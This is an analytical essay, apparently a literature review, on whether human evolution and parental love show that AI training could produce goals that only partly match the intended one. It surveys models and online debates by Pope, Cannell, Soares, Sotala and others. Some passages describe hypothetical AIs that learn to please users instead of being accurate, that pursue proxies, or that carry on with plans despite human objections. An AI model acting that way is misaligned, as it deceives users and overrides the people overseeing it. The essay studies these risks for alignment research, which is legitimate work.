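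Cosmides and Tooby note that to act on Hamilton's rule, an animal must also be able to tell which individuals are its relatives, how closely related they are, and how much helping would benefit them and harm the animal itself. It then needs a rule for combining this information into a decision. The aim of spreading its genes would not alone provide these abilities or the rule.

A person who started with only the wish to spread genes would struggle to learn from experience how to do it, because useful feedback would be rare and slow. In *Information, evolution and utility* (2006), the economists Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a successful birth. Suppose that some food raised this to 3%. By the usual statistical standards, a couple would need nearly 4,000 encounters while eating the food, and as many without it, to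 have a good chance of noticing the difference. The economist Arthur Robson argued similarly in 2001 that someone who cared only about descendants would have too few results to learn from, whereas someone who liked certain nutrients would get feedback at every meal.

Symons concludes that no mind could work by a single rule such as "maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", which the anthropologist Robin Dunbar had suggested. He compares such a mind to a chess program that contains only the rule "win". The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't rule out a mind that has a general goal as well as more specific methods. A working chess program has both detailed methods for choosing moves and a definition of winning. Similarly, a woman who loved her baby, liked ripe fruit and feared snakes could also have wanted as many descendants as possible, and acted on that wish whenever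 she could see how.

Most people evidently don't wish to spread their genes. Symons observes that everyone knows of couples with ordinary incomes and very large families, yet few people choose to copy them. Fitness is hard to perceive, which explains why people need more specific motives, but not why they ignore such an obvious opportunity to increase it.

### A model of an agent with imperfect beliefs

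Samuelson and Swinkels ask why people value anything besides descendants, if descendants are all that counts in evolution. They answer with a mathematical model in which an agent makes a single choice, such as whether to eat some food. Eating leads to success (surviving and reproducing, say) with probability p, and not eating does so with probability q. Both vary from one situation to another. The agent receives an imperfect signal about each probability and must use the same rule to turn either signal into an estimate. The model includes this restriction because no brain comes with built-in knowledge tailored to every situation.

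The agent values success at 1 and failure at 0. It may also value eating for its own sake, by an amount y. It therefore eats if

y + estimated p > estimated q.

Selection favours whichever y, the value an agent places on eating itself, produces the most successes. If the agent understands its world perfectly, the best y is zero, and an agent that cares only about descendants does strictly better than one that also enjoys eating. But if the agent misjudges close decisions, a liking or dislike for eating can correct its mistakes.

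In one example, p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the agent knows it exactly. The true q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about q is pure noise, also equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The signal averages 1/2, so the agent tends to overrate going without food. If p is 0.5 and the signal is 0.7, an agent with no liking for food refuses to eat, although eating would have raised its chance of success from 1/3 to 1/2. An agent with a y of 1/3 adds this to p, compares 0.83 with 0.7, and eats.

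The best y in this example is exactly 1/3. An agent is undecided when its estimate of q exceeds p by y. The estimate can't be more than 1, so in these undecided cases p lies somewhere between 0 and 1 − y, and averages half of that. The best y makes this average equal to the true value of q:

(1 − y)/2 = 1/3, so y = 1/3.

With a weaker liking, the agent would refuse food in some cases where eating is better on average. With a stronger one, it would eat in some cases where eating is worse. The success rates that follow from these assumptions are:

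| Agent | Chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| Values only success (y = 0) | 50.0% |
| Also has a moderate liking for eating (y = 1/3) | 52.5% |
| Likes eating so much that it always eats (y = 1) | 50.0% |
| Values only success and knows both probabilities exactly | 55.6% |

This can work even when the agent is unbiased overall. In another example, its estimates of both options are right on average, but it still does better with some dislike of one, because only its errors in close decisions matter.

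Samuelson and Swinkels argue that likings are much easier for selection to adjust than beliefs. If some people like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour whichever degree of liking works best, however complicated the effect of carrots on health is. To get the same result through beliefs, a brain would need built-in knowledge of vitamin A and what it does for the body.

The model is about choices like eating, but it extends naturally to parents. A mother who wanted descendants but felt nothing for her baby would have to estimate, each time it cried at night, how much one more feed would improve its chances, and she could easily underestimate. If she loved the baby, she would get up to feed it regardless of any such estimate.

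Samuelson and Swinkels's discussion of fear suggests why love for a baby should be so strong. Suppose a snake bite always kills, and someone crossing an infested swamp has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being bitten but otherwise notices nothing. Suppose a poisonous mushroom kills 2 in every 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is more dangerous each time, but its survivors learn to avoid it, while people who cross the swamp safely learn nothing and go back. A strong fear of snakes is therefore more useful than a strong fear of mushrooms. Neglecting a baby is probably more like crossing the swamp, since a parent could do it many times without harm and then discover the danger too late.

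However, the agent in this model values success throughout, and Samuelson and Swinkels note that it would do strictly worse if it didn't. So the model predicts people who want descendants and also love babies, food and sex. This explains the extra wants well, but not why the wish for descendants is so weak that people who could easily have more descendants don't.

### Did our ancestors lack the idea of fitness?

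In a comment on Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Quintin Pope, who writes about AI alignment, argues that people lack a wish to spread their genes because genes can't set a person's values directly. Genes affect how the brain learns and which experiences it finds rewarding, and each person then forms values over a lifetime. For example, a gene variant might make holding a baby more rewarding, and people who carried it would probably come to value babies more.

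According to Pope, no variant could have done the same for genetic fitness, because our ancestors had no concept of it. Selection therefore never favoured rewards that would lead people to value it. It would have been an enormous coincidence if the rewards that evolved without the concept had made people care about fitness once they acquired it. Pope compares this to getting a plane to land at a particular airport when you can only alter the shape of the fuselage before takeoff, and don't know where the airport is.

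Alex Flint, another commenter, said that selection changes only the blueprint for an agent, whereas AI training changes the agent itself. Pope agreed that this was the main difference and added that AI systems will presumably have a concept of human values while they are still in training. He thinks the lack of a concept of fitness fully explains why people don't pursue it, and that the human case therefore tells us almost nothing about AI.

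Pope develops the argument in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in an AI's abilities after which it no longer behaves well.) He estimates that a brain makes at least two small changes to itself every second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection makes only one slight change to the gene pool in that time. He also argues that ancestral and modern humans are two separate training runs of the same learning system, because people alive today formed their values in the modern world. On this view, modern humans are not an example of a mind trained in one environment that then went wrong in another, as the usual account holds.

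This describes an ambition to become a lawyer fairly well, which nobody could have formed on the savannah. It describes the sweet tooth less well, because people need very little experience to like sugar. And although each person's values may be new, the rewards that helped to form them are old. Selection shaped those rewards in an environment where they led to many surviving children. They now lead to few, so this is still a case of something that stopped working when the environment changed.

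In the same discussion, James Payor objected that gradient descent doesn't have a separate set of values to adjust either. It makes whatever small changes improve the results, anywhere in the system, so he expected it to build a mess much as selection did. He also doubted that our ancestors had no relevant concept, since they could surely think about having many descendants or about their family's power. He said he valued some of these things himself.

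Pope granted that ancestral humans had ideas related to fitness, but he held that the difference between these ideas and fitness matters, because rewards that led people to value their family's power would not make them donate sperm as often as possible. He added that people are more likely to value these ideas than fitness itself, as his account predicts. He also noted that an action's effects on fitness appear so late that they could rarely influence what a person learns to want.

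Even the modern concept of spreading one's genes is somewhat indefinite. Tooby and Cosmides point out that what best spreads some of an individual's genes doesn't best spread all of them. For example, children get mitochondrial genes only from their mother, so a man's own copies die with him no matter how many children he has.

Grandchildren are a more serious difficulty for Pope. A person who wanted as many surviving grandchildren as possible would come much closer to maximizing fitness than people do, and our ancestors knew what a grandchild was. If a missing concept were the only obstacle, selection could have strengthened this wish until it outweighed the desires for comfort and status. Many people hope for grandchildren, but few would find having a hundred more appealing than having five.

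For selection to favour a wish for many grandchildren, people needed more than the concept. Some had to want many grandchildren and plan for them, their plans had to work better than ordinary feelings did, and genetic differences had to affect how strong the wish was. Any of these conditions might have failed. A forager who tried to calculate which friendships would lead to the most grandchildren may have chosen worse than one who simply liked loyal people. It may also be easy for a gene variant to strengthen the response to a baby's cry, but very hard for one to strengthen a wish that depends on an idea each person has to learn. Nobody knows which obstacle mattered most, but if any of them mattered, a learner can have a suitable concept and still not come to value what it refers to.

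### Is love an efficient way to pursue fitness?

In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Jacob Cannell argues that a complicated set of proxies is the best design for a brain that runs on about 20 watts, and he denies that relying on them is a failure. He argues that a mind that tried to calculate everything from first principles would do miserably.

Samuelson and Swinkels mention that human brains use an unusual amount of energy, that babies' large heads make childbirth dangerous, and that human children take a long time to develop. The brainpower needed for extra calculation could easily have done our ancestors more harm than good.

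But a proxy can be efficient either as a rule for reaching some other goal or as a goal in itself. A chess player who can't calculate every line of play may follow the rule of keeping her queen safe, but her goal is still to win, so she sacrifices the queen when she sees that doing so wins the game. If love of children were a rule of this kind, parents would set it aside whenever something else would clearly do more for their fitness. They don't. The Puerto Rican parents grieved for the switched child they had raised, and few men donate sperm.

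Cannell could answer that it also takes effort to keep checking a proxy against fitness. In ancestral conditions, the check would seldom have changed a parent's decision, so the cheapest reliable design was a parent who simply loved the child. This is a plausible account of why selection produced such parents. It also means that the child, and not fitness, is what the parent cares about. Efficiency explains how the replacement came about, but doesn't make it any less of a replacement. (Cannell's further claim, that humanity's huge numbers make it a success by evolution's standard, doesn't depend on what any parent wants.)

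### What if the learner knows the goal?

People worked out the idea of inclusive fitness only in the twentieth century, after almost all the selection that shaped them had already happened. Many AI models, by contrast, learn from large amounts of text that describe what people want, and may understand their developers' aims quite well before the later training meant to make them pursue those aims. The explanations make different predictions about these models.

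| Explanation | Why people lack the wish | Prediction for a learner that has the concept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cues | Selection could only build responses to things our ancestors could notice | It may still pursue the cues, since knowing a goal isn't the same as wanting it |
| Imperfect beliefs | Explains only why people have other wants as well | It needs fewer other wants if it also judges well what serves the goal |
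| Missing concept | Selection couldn't favour rewards for something nobody could think of | Human history gives no reason to expect the gap |
| Limited energy | Calculating fitness cost too much | It will still use proxies wherever calculation is expensive |

An agent can know the goal without having accurate beliefs about how to achieve it, and Samuelson and Swinkels's model concerns the accuracy of those beliefs. Suppose an AI knows that its developers want programs without errors, but often can't tell whether its own programs contain any. A liking for tidy code might then improve its results, just as a liking for food improved the agent's. Better judgement would usually make such a liking less valuable, but Samuelson and Swinkels give one example in which the agent needs a built-in preference only in the situation where its information is better.

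Cannell disagrees with Pope about how closely AI development resembles evolution, and sees the resemblance at two levels. A genome specifies a brain's initial structure and how it learns, and a short piece of computer code does the same for an AI. Engineers then keep the code that works and discard the rest, much as selection does with genes, except that engineers can think ahead and combine ideas from many earlier experiments. Cannell was replying to TekhneMakre, who had argued that the criteria people use day to day to choose between designs could produce a powerful AI that doesn't share their deeper aims.

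Pope seems right that we can't learn from human history what selection would have done with people who understood fitness all along. But a learner with the right concept won't necessarily adopt the right goal. Suppose an AI is trained to answer questions and rewarded when users approve of its answers, and users approve only of accurate ones. An AI that wants to be accurate and an AI that wants to please will then give the same answers and earn the same rewards. Both may know what accuracy is. Since the training doesn't favor either want, which one the AI ends up with will depend on something else, such as which is easier to learn.

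Developers who notice this can include questions on which the pleasing answer is false, and reward the AI for giving the accurate one. Natural selection can't set up such cases in advance. No ancestral man ever had to choose between raising one more child and visiting a clinic that would give him fifteen, so selection could not favour the men who would have chosen the clinic.

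## Is love of children a partial success for natural selection or a different goal?

In most families, caring for a child also helps pass on the child's genes, so parents rarely have to show which of the two matters to them. Writers on AI have invented cases that would force parents to choose. People who agreed about what parents would do in these cases could still disagree about whether selection had partly succeeded, because some judge success by individual motives, others judge it by the number of human beings, and some doubt that natural selection has a target at all.

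### Would parents mind losing the genes?

One of these cases is the treatment that would replace children's DNA with healthier machinery. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say some people might refuse it at first, but they expect nearly everyone to accept it eventually. They conclude that most people don't care about genetic fitness in any deep sense, though people may care about passing on some of their traits.

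Even if their prediction is right, it doesn't fully support this conclusion. The treatment offers a long and healthy life, and a mother who placed some value on her genes could still value her daughter's health more. A better test would offer two equally good treatments, one of which left the DNA in place. Most parents would probably just ask which treatment was safer. If they wouldn't pay even a little extra to keep the DNA, it would be hard to argue that they cared about it.

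Soares also asks whether parents would protest that almost all the value at stake had been destroyed if their children's minds were moved onto computers. He expects that they would go on loving their children. But PashaKamyshev, a parent who commented on the post, doesn't believe that such a transfer is possible. Anyone who thinks the computer would contain only an imitation of the child would refuse in order to save the child's life, whatever they thought about genes, so a refusal would show very little about whether parents value genes. Acceptance would show more, but even a parent who thought losing the genes was a real but minor pity wouldn't protest that almost all the value had been destroyed.

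A sterile child is a much more realistic case. Suppose a two-year-old becomes sterile, and raising it will prevent its parents from having another child, who could expect to have two children. The sterile child can make up for this only by helping its relatives. It would have to help its brothers and sisters raise two more children than they could have raised without it. So a mother who cared only about spreading her genes would usually neglect the sterile child and have another baby.

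Hardly any parents would do this. Some cancer treatments leave children infertile, and parents still agree to them because they want the child to live. This is good evidence that parents value the child itself, as both the correlate and component readings predict. It doesn't show that they place no value on grandchildren, because they may also grieve for the ones they won't have.

Soares's most extreme case is an offer to kill you and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. A pure fitness-maximizer would consider this almost the best offer anyone could make. Soares expects people to find it abhorrent. But he would gladly be replaced in a similar way by something that pursued what he would want on full reflection, partly because he thinks it would soon bring him back.

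Most people would surely refuse to die for their genes, but they would also refuse to die for many other things they value somewhat, such as opera. A more informative test compares different rewards for the same sacrifice. Many parents would at least consider dying to guarantee their children long and happy lives, but very few would consider dying for more copies of their DNA. PashaKamyshev points to soldiers who die for their families, but these soldiers also love their families, so we can't infer from their sacrifice whether they died out of love or to spread their genes.

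### Are imagined answers good evidence?

Martin Randall objected that a secret fitness-maximizer would refuse such offers too. Alex Flint replied that people can still consult their own feelings in private. Randall didn't think this solved the problem, because people are imperfect liars and a mind that hid its aims from others might do better if it also hid them from itself. He said that people might also avoid looking for an answer they expected to be embarrassing, and that any realistic theory of human values predicts that people will mostly say and think what is socially acceptable.

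Behaviour is therefore the better guide, and men don't quietly queue at sperm banks.

Imagined answers can also change with experience. PashaKamyshev reports having thought exactly like Soares eight years earlier, but disagreeing with almost every point after marrying and having a child. PashaKamyshev would consider giving up enjoying beautiful sights, which Soares refused to do, in return for ten more children, provided that they were with the same wife, came painlessly, and had enough resources for a good start in life. These conditions suggest that PashaKamyshev wants a large and happy family, because someone who only wanted to spread genes wouldn't care who the other parent was, except as it affected the children's prospects.

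### Did selection favour DNA or the information in it?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who commented on Soares's post, questioned whether DNA-free children would be a failure by selection's standard. People have always passed on their genetic information in DNA, so the history of selection fits a target of making more DNA and a target of making more copies of the information, in whatever form, equally well. Similarly, if a shop has paid its staff a bonus for every coat they sold but has only ever stocked wool coats, we can't tell from its past payments whether a nylon coat would earn the bonus.

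A comment under Jacob Cannell's essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) lists several possible targets of natural selection that fit the past equally well. Selection could have favoured copies in physical DNA, copies in physical or accurately simulated DNA, or copies in anything that works like DNA. The commenter adds that the list could go on forever.

These targets give different verdicts on a future without DNA, but not on small families:

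| Supposed target | New machinery discards the genetic information | New medium preserves the genetic information | Couple has two children but could have raised six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNA molecules | Failure | Failure | Falls short |
| Genetic information in any medium | Failure | Success | Falls short |
| Any inherited pattern, including traits | Success if the parents' traits persist | Success | Falls short |

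Turner's objection is therefore a good reason not to treat DNA-free children as a clear failure. It doesn't apply to contraception or the shortage of sperm donors, because more children would mean more copies on any of these definitions. Widening the target further to include ideas would make failure hard to define, because almost any influence on the future would then count as success, including a childless teacher's influence on her pupils.

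The ambiguity also affects how to interpret what parents say. Another commenter, the gears to ascension, cares whether children have genomes, but explains this as wanting them to keep everything the genome now does for them, except its harmful effects. This wish is compatible with children losing all their DNA.

David Johnston, replying to Turner, suggested trying to settle the matter by asking what a programmer who had designed evolution would have wanted it to achieve. He immediately conceded that this probably begs the question.

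Soares had anticipated the problem in his post. He agrees that evolution can't want anything, and that asking whether it "wanted" descendants or copies of the genome is nonsense. But this doesn't reassure him, because he thinks that if evolution could tell us it had meant DNA, we wouldn't particularly care. He fears that an AI would treat us the same way, noticing that people might object to its plans on some interpretations of what they want, and carrying on regardless.

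This is a good answer to anyone who hopes that a clearer target would have made people pursue it, because knowing what a process selected for doesn't give you a reason to want it. But it is a poor defence of the DNA example. Turner asked why Soares had brought up genomes if he accepted that there was no fact about whether selection targeted them. Without such a fact, parents who gave up their DNA wouldn't show how far people had departed from the target.

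### Do human numbers show that selection succeeded?

Cannell's essay instead argues that we should judge evolution by how many copies of genes it produces, as we would judge any other optimization process by its score. If a typical great ape species counts as a mild success, he reckons that humanity has done more than 10,000 times as well. The growth of human intelligence led to far more copies of human genes, whatever people think or want.

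A species could become so intelligent that it preferred other activities to reproducing, and then die out. Cannell argues that if this happened often, we might find traces of intelligent dinosaurs or the ruins of cities built by ancient elephants. As far as he knows, we don't. He allows that our own survival is weak evidence, since nobody would be here to discuss it if our ancestors had died out, but he thinks this doesn't explain the lack of ruins from other species.

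The missing ruins are not much evidence either, because there would also be none if no other species had ever become intelligent enough to build a city. That seems by far the most likely explanation. A comment under the essay makes this point, and also suggests that intelligent species might usually move beyond biology, with the first to do so leaving little opportunity for a second. Either way, we know of only one species with human-level technology, and its history isn't over.

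Cannell describes evolution's solution as many layers of protection, each of which fails in many individuals, and he doesn't claim that every human motive serves reproduction. Some people in every age have also deliberately tried to have many descendants, and their genes would spread if the other layers failed too often. Cannell wonders what else was driving the old nobility, with their talk of bloodlines. He mentions that he was about to have a child himself, for reasons he couldn't yet fully explain.

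He denies that the failures matter. In many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce, and selection works because some do worse than others. So he thinks we should judge whether evolution has failed by looking at the species, not at one person's choices.

TekhneMakre, replying in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, distinguishes people who can't have more children from people who could if they tried. A deer that starves before it can mate is no evidence of what deer want, but if a healthy man knows he could easily have several more children and prefers not to, we learn a good deal about what he wants. Cannell answers that trying makes no difference to evolution, and that a choice not to reproduce is simply the failure of a different organ. He is right about the effect on the gene pool. But the argument about AI concerns what a mind ends up pursuing, so we need to know why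 someone has no children.

### Is growth a by-product of power?

Cannell also argues that any mismatch between human wishes and genetic fitness must have had only small effects. People have been reshaping the world to suit themselves for about 10,000 years. If their wishes had been badly at odds with fitness, he reasons, the result should have scored badly on fitness, but it scored extremely well.

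Human power has grown so much that the population can rise even if people care much less about reproduction than about other things. Suppose technology makes a population 10,000 times as capable of supporting children, while the share of that capacity its members use to have children falls from 50% to 1%. The population can still grow 200-fold, because 10,000 × 1/50 = 200.

TekhneMakre makes a similar point. People seek power because it is useful for almost any purpose, and a more powerful species can feed more of its young. The resulting extra copies of DNA may therefore be weak evidence of what people want. Their choices once they have enough power to choose freely would be better evidence, and so far greater wealth and control over births have tended to go with smaller families.

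A commenter defending Cannell's side suggests measuring a species' success by its total body mass, and says that only cattle beat humans on this measure, because people breed them for food. But a high score doesn't prove that a species pursues its own fitness, because by that reasoning cattle would have a better grasp of fitness than humans do.

The growth of human populations isn't wholly a by-product, though. People paid for clean water, doctors and vaccines partly because parents wanted their children to live. When those measures saved children, love of children was increasing fitness much as it always had. TekhneMakre's point therefore applies better to the invention of the tractor than to the treatment of childhood diseases.

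Cannell objects that calling the growth temporary assumes the disaster it is meant to prove, and he says we should go by history, not predictions. TekhneMakre replies that people's present intentions are also part of the historical evidence. Many people, including TekhneMakre, hope that the increase of DNA will stop being what shapes the future. Cannell similarly says in the comments on his essay that we'd eventually want some separation from reproductive fitness, because the alternative is to "be fruitful and multiply, forever".

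That is an awkward thing for him to say if the question is what humans value, but less so if the question is only whether they have avoided extinction so far, which they have.

### Does selection favour larger populations?

TekhneMakre's main objection is that Cannell has chosen the wrong score. Natural selection makes a gene variant more common relative to its rivals in the same population. It doesn't generally increase the total number of animals. TekhneMakre illustrates this with two imaginary genes:

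- Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, but each copy makes every member reproduce slightly less.
- Gene B makes its carriers reproduce slightly less than other members, but each copy makes every member reproduce slightly more.

As a simple numerical example, suppose that each animal has a single parent and inherits its genes unchanged. When no animal has gene A, the average animal leaves 1.2 offspring. This average falls in proportion to the share of carriers, reaching 0.8 when every animal has the gene. At every stage of the spread, carriers leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers.

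In a hypothetical population of 1,000 animals, 100 carry gene A. Each non-carrier leaves 1.16 offspring and each carrier leaves 1.276. The next generation has about 128 carriers and 1,044 non-carriers, so the carriers' share has risen from 10% to 10.9%. It keeps rising because carriers leave more offspring than non-carriers in every generation. Once about two-thirds of the animals have the gene, the population starts to shrink. When all of them have it, each leaves only 0.88 offspring, and the species declines toward extinction.

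Gene B does the opposite. Suppose non-carriers leave 0.9 offspring each when no animal has the gene, rising to 1.3 as it spreads to the whole species. Carriers always leave 10% fewer than non-carriers. If every animal had gene B, each would leave 1.17 offspring and the species would grow. But if half of them have it, non-carriers leave 1.1 offspring and carriers only 0.99, so the gene becomes rarer. Eventually it disappears and the species shrinks.

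| Gene | Offspring per animal if none have it | Offspring per animal if all have it | Effect of selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.2 | 0.88 | Spreads to every animal |
| B | 0.9 | 1.17 | Disappears |

Something like gene A exists in nature. Kaj Sotala, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, uses a textbook's example of bushes that evolve trunks. The first few trees shade the bushes around them and take their water, so the trees spread. But a trunk takes a lot of resources to grow, and once the whole population is trees, they shade each other and produce less fruit than the bushes did.

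Cannell replies that gene A would eventually fail by destroying its own species, so selection among larger groups tends to favour defences against such genes. He points out that a species consists of many local populations with limited mixing, so a harmful gene may ruin one without reaching the others. TekhneMakre doesn't deny that this can happen, but thinks that nearly all the selection that builds something as complicated as a brain is between rival genes in the same population.

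In the comments on Soares's post, Kenoubi raised the related objection that if only relative frequency mattered, population size wouldn't matter, even at zero, yet a gene in an extinct species is no longer in any living thing. TekhneMakre accepted this too. Extinction affects which species we see, but it doesn't follow that selection shaped human motives to prevent extinction.

Biologists and philosophers also disagree about how to describe selection between groups. Bourrat, in *Levels of Selection Are Artefacts of Different Fitness Temporal Measures*, argues that it is a by-product of selection between individuals and another way of looking at the same process. If he is right, the success of a species isn't a target of selection separate from individual success. *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* suggests that relative frequency is the target only in species that reproduce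 sexually, and that selection in general favours having more descendants. Humans reproduce sexually, so TekhneMakre's objection would still apply to them.

Cannell insists that none of this affects his conclusion, because humanity scores highly on any reasonable measure. Relative frequency is a counterexample, because it can't increase for humanity as a whole. When a population grows from a million to eight billion, some variants of a gene gain share and others lose it, but the shares still add up to 100%.

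Measures that compare species rank different ones first. In *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* (2024), tailcalled points out that the most numerous species is supposedly a tiny ocean bacterium, *Pelagibacter communis*, with about 10²⁸ individuals. Trees rank first by mass, and algae and grasses by the energy flowing through living things. One commenter proposes counting all the energy a species controls, including energy from power stations and car engines, which puts humans first. That measure seems chosen to give the expected answer, and it has little to do with copying genes.

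Sotala, commenting on tailcalled's post, thinks asking about the inclusive fitness of a species is something of a category mistake. Biologists usually assign fitness to types of organism within a species. Another commenter mentions sharks that eat their siblings in the womb. The first shark to do this improved its own fitness, but the habit might have harmed the species.

### Is fitness a target at all?

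Sotala goes further and denies that selection was aiming at fitness even within a population. He asks us to imagine someone who breeds moths because she likes pale ones. Every moth carries two copies of a colour gene, which comes in a light and a dark variant. Of her 100 moths, 36 have two light copies, 48 have one of each, and 16 have two dark copies. She lets all of the first group breed, along with 36 of the mixed moths and 8 of the dark ones. If each contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation, the result is as follows:

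| Variant | Copies before | Copies after | Fitness (copies after ÷ copies before) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 120 | 5,400 | 45 |
| Dark | 80 | 2,600 | 32.5 |

The breeder wanted pale moths, not fit ones. The light variant has the higher fitness, but that figure only measures how strongly she favoured it. If she had preferred dark moths, the dark variant would have had the higher fitness. Sotala argues that the same is true when birds do the selecting. In sooty English cities, dark moths were harder for birds to see, so the dark variant spread. When the air became cleaner, the light variant spread again. In his view, selection favoured one colour and then the other, not a single thing called fitness throughout.

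*Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports part of this. It examines four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that under each one, fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. This would explain why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

Sotala concludes that we should compare people's motives with the traits that selection actually favoured. Selection favoured ancestors who cared for their children, and people still do. It also favoured wanting other things, so a person who gives more weight to those other things isn't departing from what selection produced. He adds that people limited their families long before modern contraception, for instance by killing or neglecting infants, and that foragers tended to have smaller families than farmers. Small modern families may therefore reflect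 an old way of weighing children against other goods rather than a new malfunction. A critic in the comments replies that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception, because the mother has already gone through the dangers and physical strain of pregnancy.

The best reply to Sotala's main claim is that fitness follows from colour when a breeder chooses, but the favoured colour follows from fitness in the wild. The reply's writer accepts that the breeder is selecting for colour, since she decides which colour she likes and that determines fitness. In the wild, soot or clean air determines which moths survive and reproduce, and therefore which colour is favoured. If colours became more common at random, Sotala would be right to treat each as a separate target. But the favoured colour changes whenever the other one is better for survival, which suggests that survival and reproduction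 are closer to what selection is favouring than any colour is.

Sotala's bacteria example is the hardest for this reply to explain. A strain that makes a poison and its antidote can kill its rivals. Once all the survivors have the antidote, making the poison wastes energy, so selection removes it. The antidote then becomes useless and disappears too, which makes the poison useful again. Sotala compares this to rewarding a program for winning at Go, and then rewarding it for losing. The comparison seems wrong, because the bacteria that leave more descendants spread at every stage, and only the traits that help them do so change. The bacteria are more like a Go program that drops an opening move once its opponents have learned to defend against it.

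There is another problem with judging people by the traits that selection favoured. If we identify the target by looking at which motives spread, people's motives will always match it. A father who loves his children and a father who prefers hunting would both be successes, as long as both preferences came from ancestors who did well. Sotala's view does make a prediction that could have been false, that old motives will persist in new surroundings, but Soares expects this too.

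In the comments, Sotala distinguishes weak and strong versions of the argument from evolution. He accepts the weak version, that a motive keeps operating regardless of its original function, so its effects may change when the surroundings do. He rejects the strong version, that human behaviour has become completely divorced from what selection favoured and that we should expect the same of AI. His critic replies that the weak version is the whole argument, and that nothing important depends on calling fitness the objective. After this, they mainly disagree about how much behaviour will change.

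### What can natural selection fail at?

TekhneMakre first argued that humans are misaligned with evolution, but came to think this was the wrong way to put it. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre concedes that evolution has no utility function, meaning no ranking of possible futures that guides what it does. TekhneMakre compares evolution to a program that searches for faster computer chip designs. The program may find an excellent design, but it has no preference about anything beyond the search.

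Cannell maintains that evolution is an optimizer all the same. It moves populations in a definite direction, and he calls that direction its utility function. TekhneMakre agrees about the direction but thinks the term is misleading, since we want AI systems to respect human goals for the future, and evolution has no goals of that kind. To make the difference clear, TekhneMakre separates two relationships:

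- A mind is *selection-misaligned* with a process that strongly favoured one thing if the mind ends up pursuing something else.
- A mind is *values-misaligned* with its maker if the maker has goals and the mind goes off and tramples on them.

TekhneMakre thinks people are selection-misaligned with the process that produced the human lineage, but can't be values-misaligned with it, because it has no values. Conceding this means giving up the claim that people let evolution down. It leaves the argument about AI mostly intact, because that argument requires only a process that favours one thing and produces a mind that pursues another.

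### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Several of these disputes are about facts. Whether parents would give up their children's DNA for better health could be tested with a future technology. We can calculate whether gene A spreads and gene B disappears once we know how they affect reproduction, and biologists can investigate how often competition between groups changes the result. Historians and demographers can study how much of human population growth came from people wanting children and how much from better farming adopted for other reasons.

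Other disputes would remain even if we knew all of this. One is about what counts as success. In the comments on his essay, Cannell says that by success he means only avoiding extinction or near-extinction. His opponent guesses that the future will contain about 1% of what evolution would ideally "want", and regards that as a failure. Cannell answers that we don't call someone with $100 billion a failure at getting rich just because the most anyone could own is perhaps $100 trillion. Each is right by his own standard. Another commenter observes that people could pursue fitness much less than they do, for example by not caring about children at all, or much more, for example if men spent their life savings on the privilege of donating sperm.

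Whether to judge by individuals or by the species is also a choice of standard, and it depends on the question. Cannell looks at the species, which is the right standard for asking whether intelligence tends to lead to extinction, though one species is a very small sample. Partial internalization is a claim about motives, and the size of the human population can't establish it, just as the number of cattle doesn't show what a cow wants. Parents' love for a sterile child is better evidence. They love the child, which is a different goal from fitness even though children count toward fitness.

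## What would follow for an AI that took on its training goal only in part?

If AI training succeeds about as well as natural selection did with parents, developers who try to build a system that does good will get one that values people's welfare to some extent, along with many things nobody intended. Anyone who finds parental love reassuring about AI would expect a tolerable outcome. Soares expects such a future to be worth very little, because he thinks the AI's aims and ours will diverge once it has far more options than it had in training.

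The AI could want for people exactly what they want for themselves, but want other things more. Or it could want a proxy, something that merely went along with people's welfare during training. Even a little genuine concern for people might be worth a great deal to us, whereas a proxy might end up worth nothing, however strongly the AI wants it.

### How much does a little concern buy?

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI controls 100 units of resources and wants two things. One is useless to humans, such as solved puzzles, and has a weight of 0.9. The other is human welfare, with a weight of 0.1. If the AI spends x units on puzzles and y on people, it tries to make

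0.9 × f(x) + 0.1 × f(y)

as large as possible, where x + y = 100 and f describes how its satisfaction grows with spending.

If satisfaction grows in proportion to spending, f(x) = x. Moving one unit from people to puzzles then gains 0.9 and loses 0.1, so the AI keeps moving units until people have none. People would get nothing even if the weights were 0.51 and 0.49.

Now suppose that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction, so that f is a logarithm. An extra unit is worth 0.9/x when the AI spends it on puzzles and 0.1/y when it spends it on people. The AI does best where these are equal, at x = 90 and y = 10. Other assumptions give other splits:

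| How satisfaction grows with spending | Puzzles | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion | 100 | 0 |
| As the square root | 98.8 | 1.2 |
| As the logarithm | 90 | 10 |
| In proportion, but puzzles stop mattering after 60 units | 60 | 40 |

Most human wants have diminishing returns. A woman who cares more about her work than about family life may still have a child, because a tenth hour at the office is worth less to her than a first hour at home. An AI's wants might not be like this. It could soon satisfy a wish for a tidy server room, but it would always have more to do if it wanted to solve as many puzzles as possible. So if we know only that an AI gives human welfare a weight of 0.1, we can say almost nothing about how much it will do for people until we also know whether its other wants have diminishing returns.

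Where returns do diminish, even a tiny share could be generous. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so a billionth of them would be at least 100. One commenter on Soares's post says that the difference between 10⁻¹⁸ of the possible value and none is basically nothing, but not literally nothing. That is a reasonable way to compare possible futures for the universe, but an odd way to describe the difference for people alive now, who would survive in only one of the two outcomes.

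### Does every mismatch grow?

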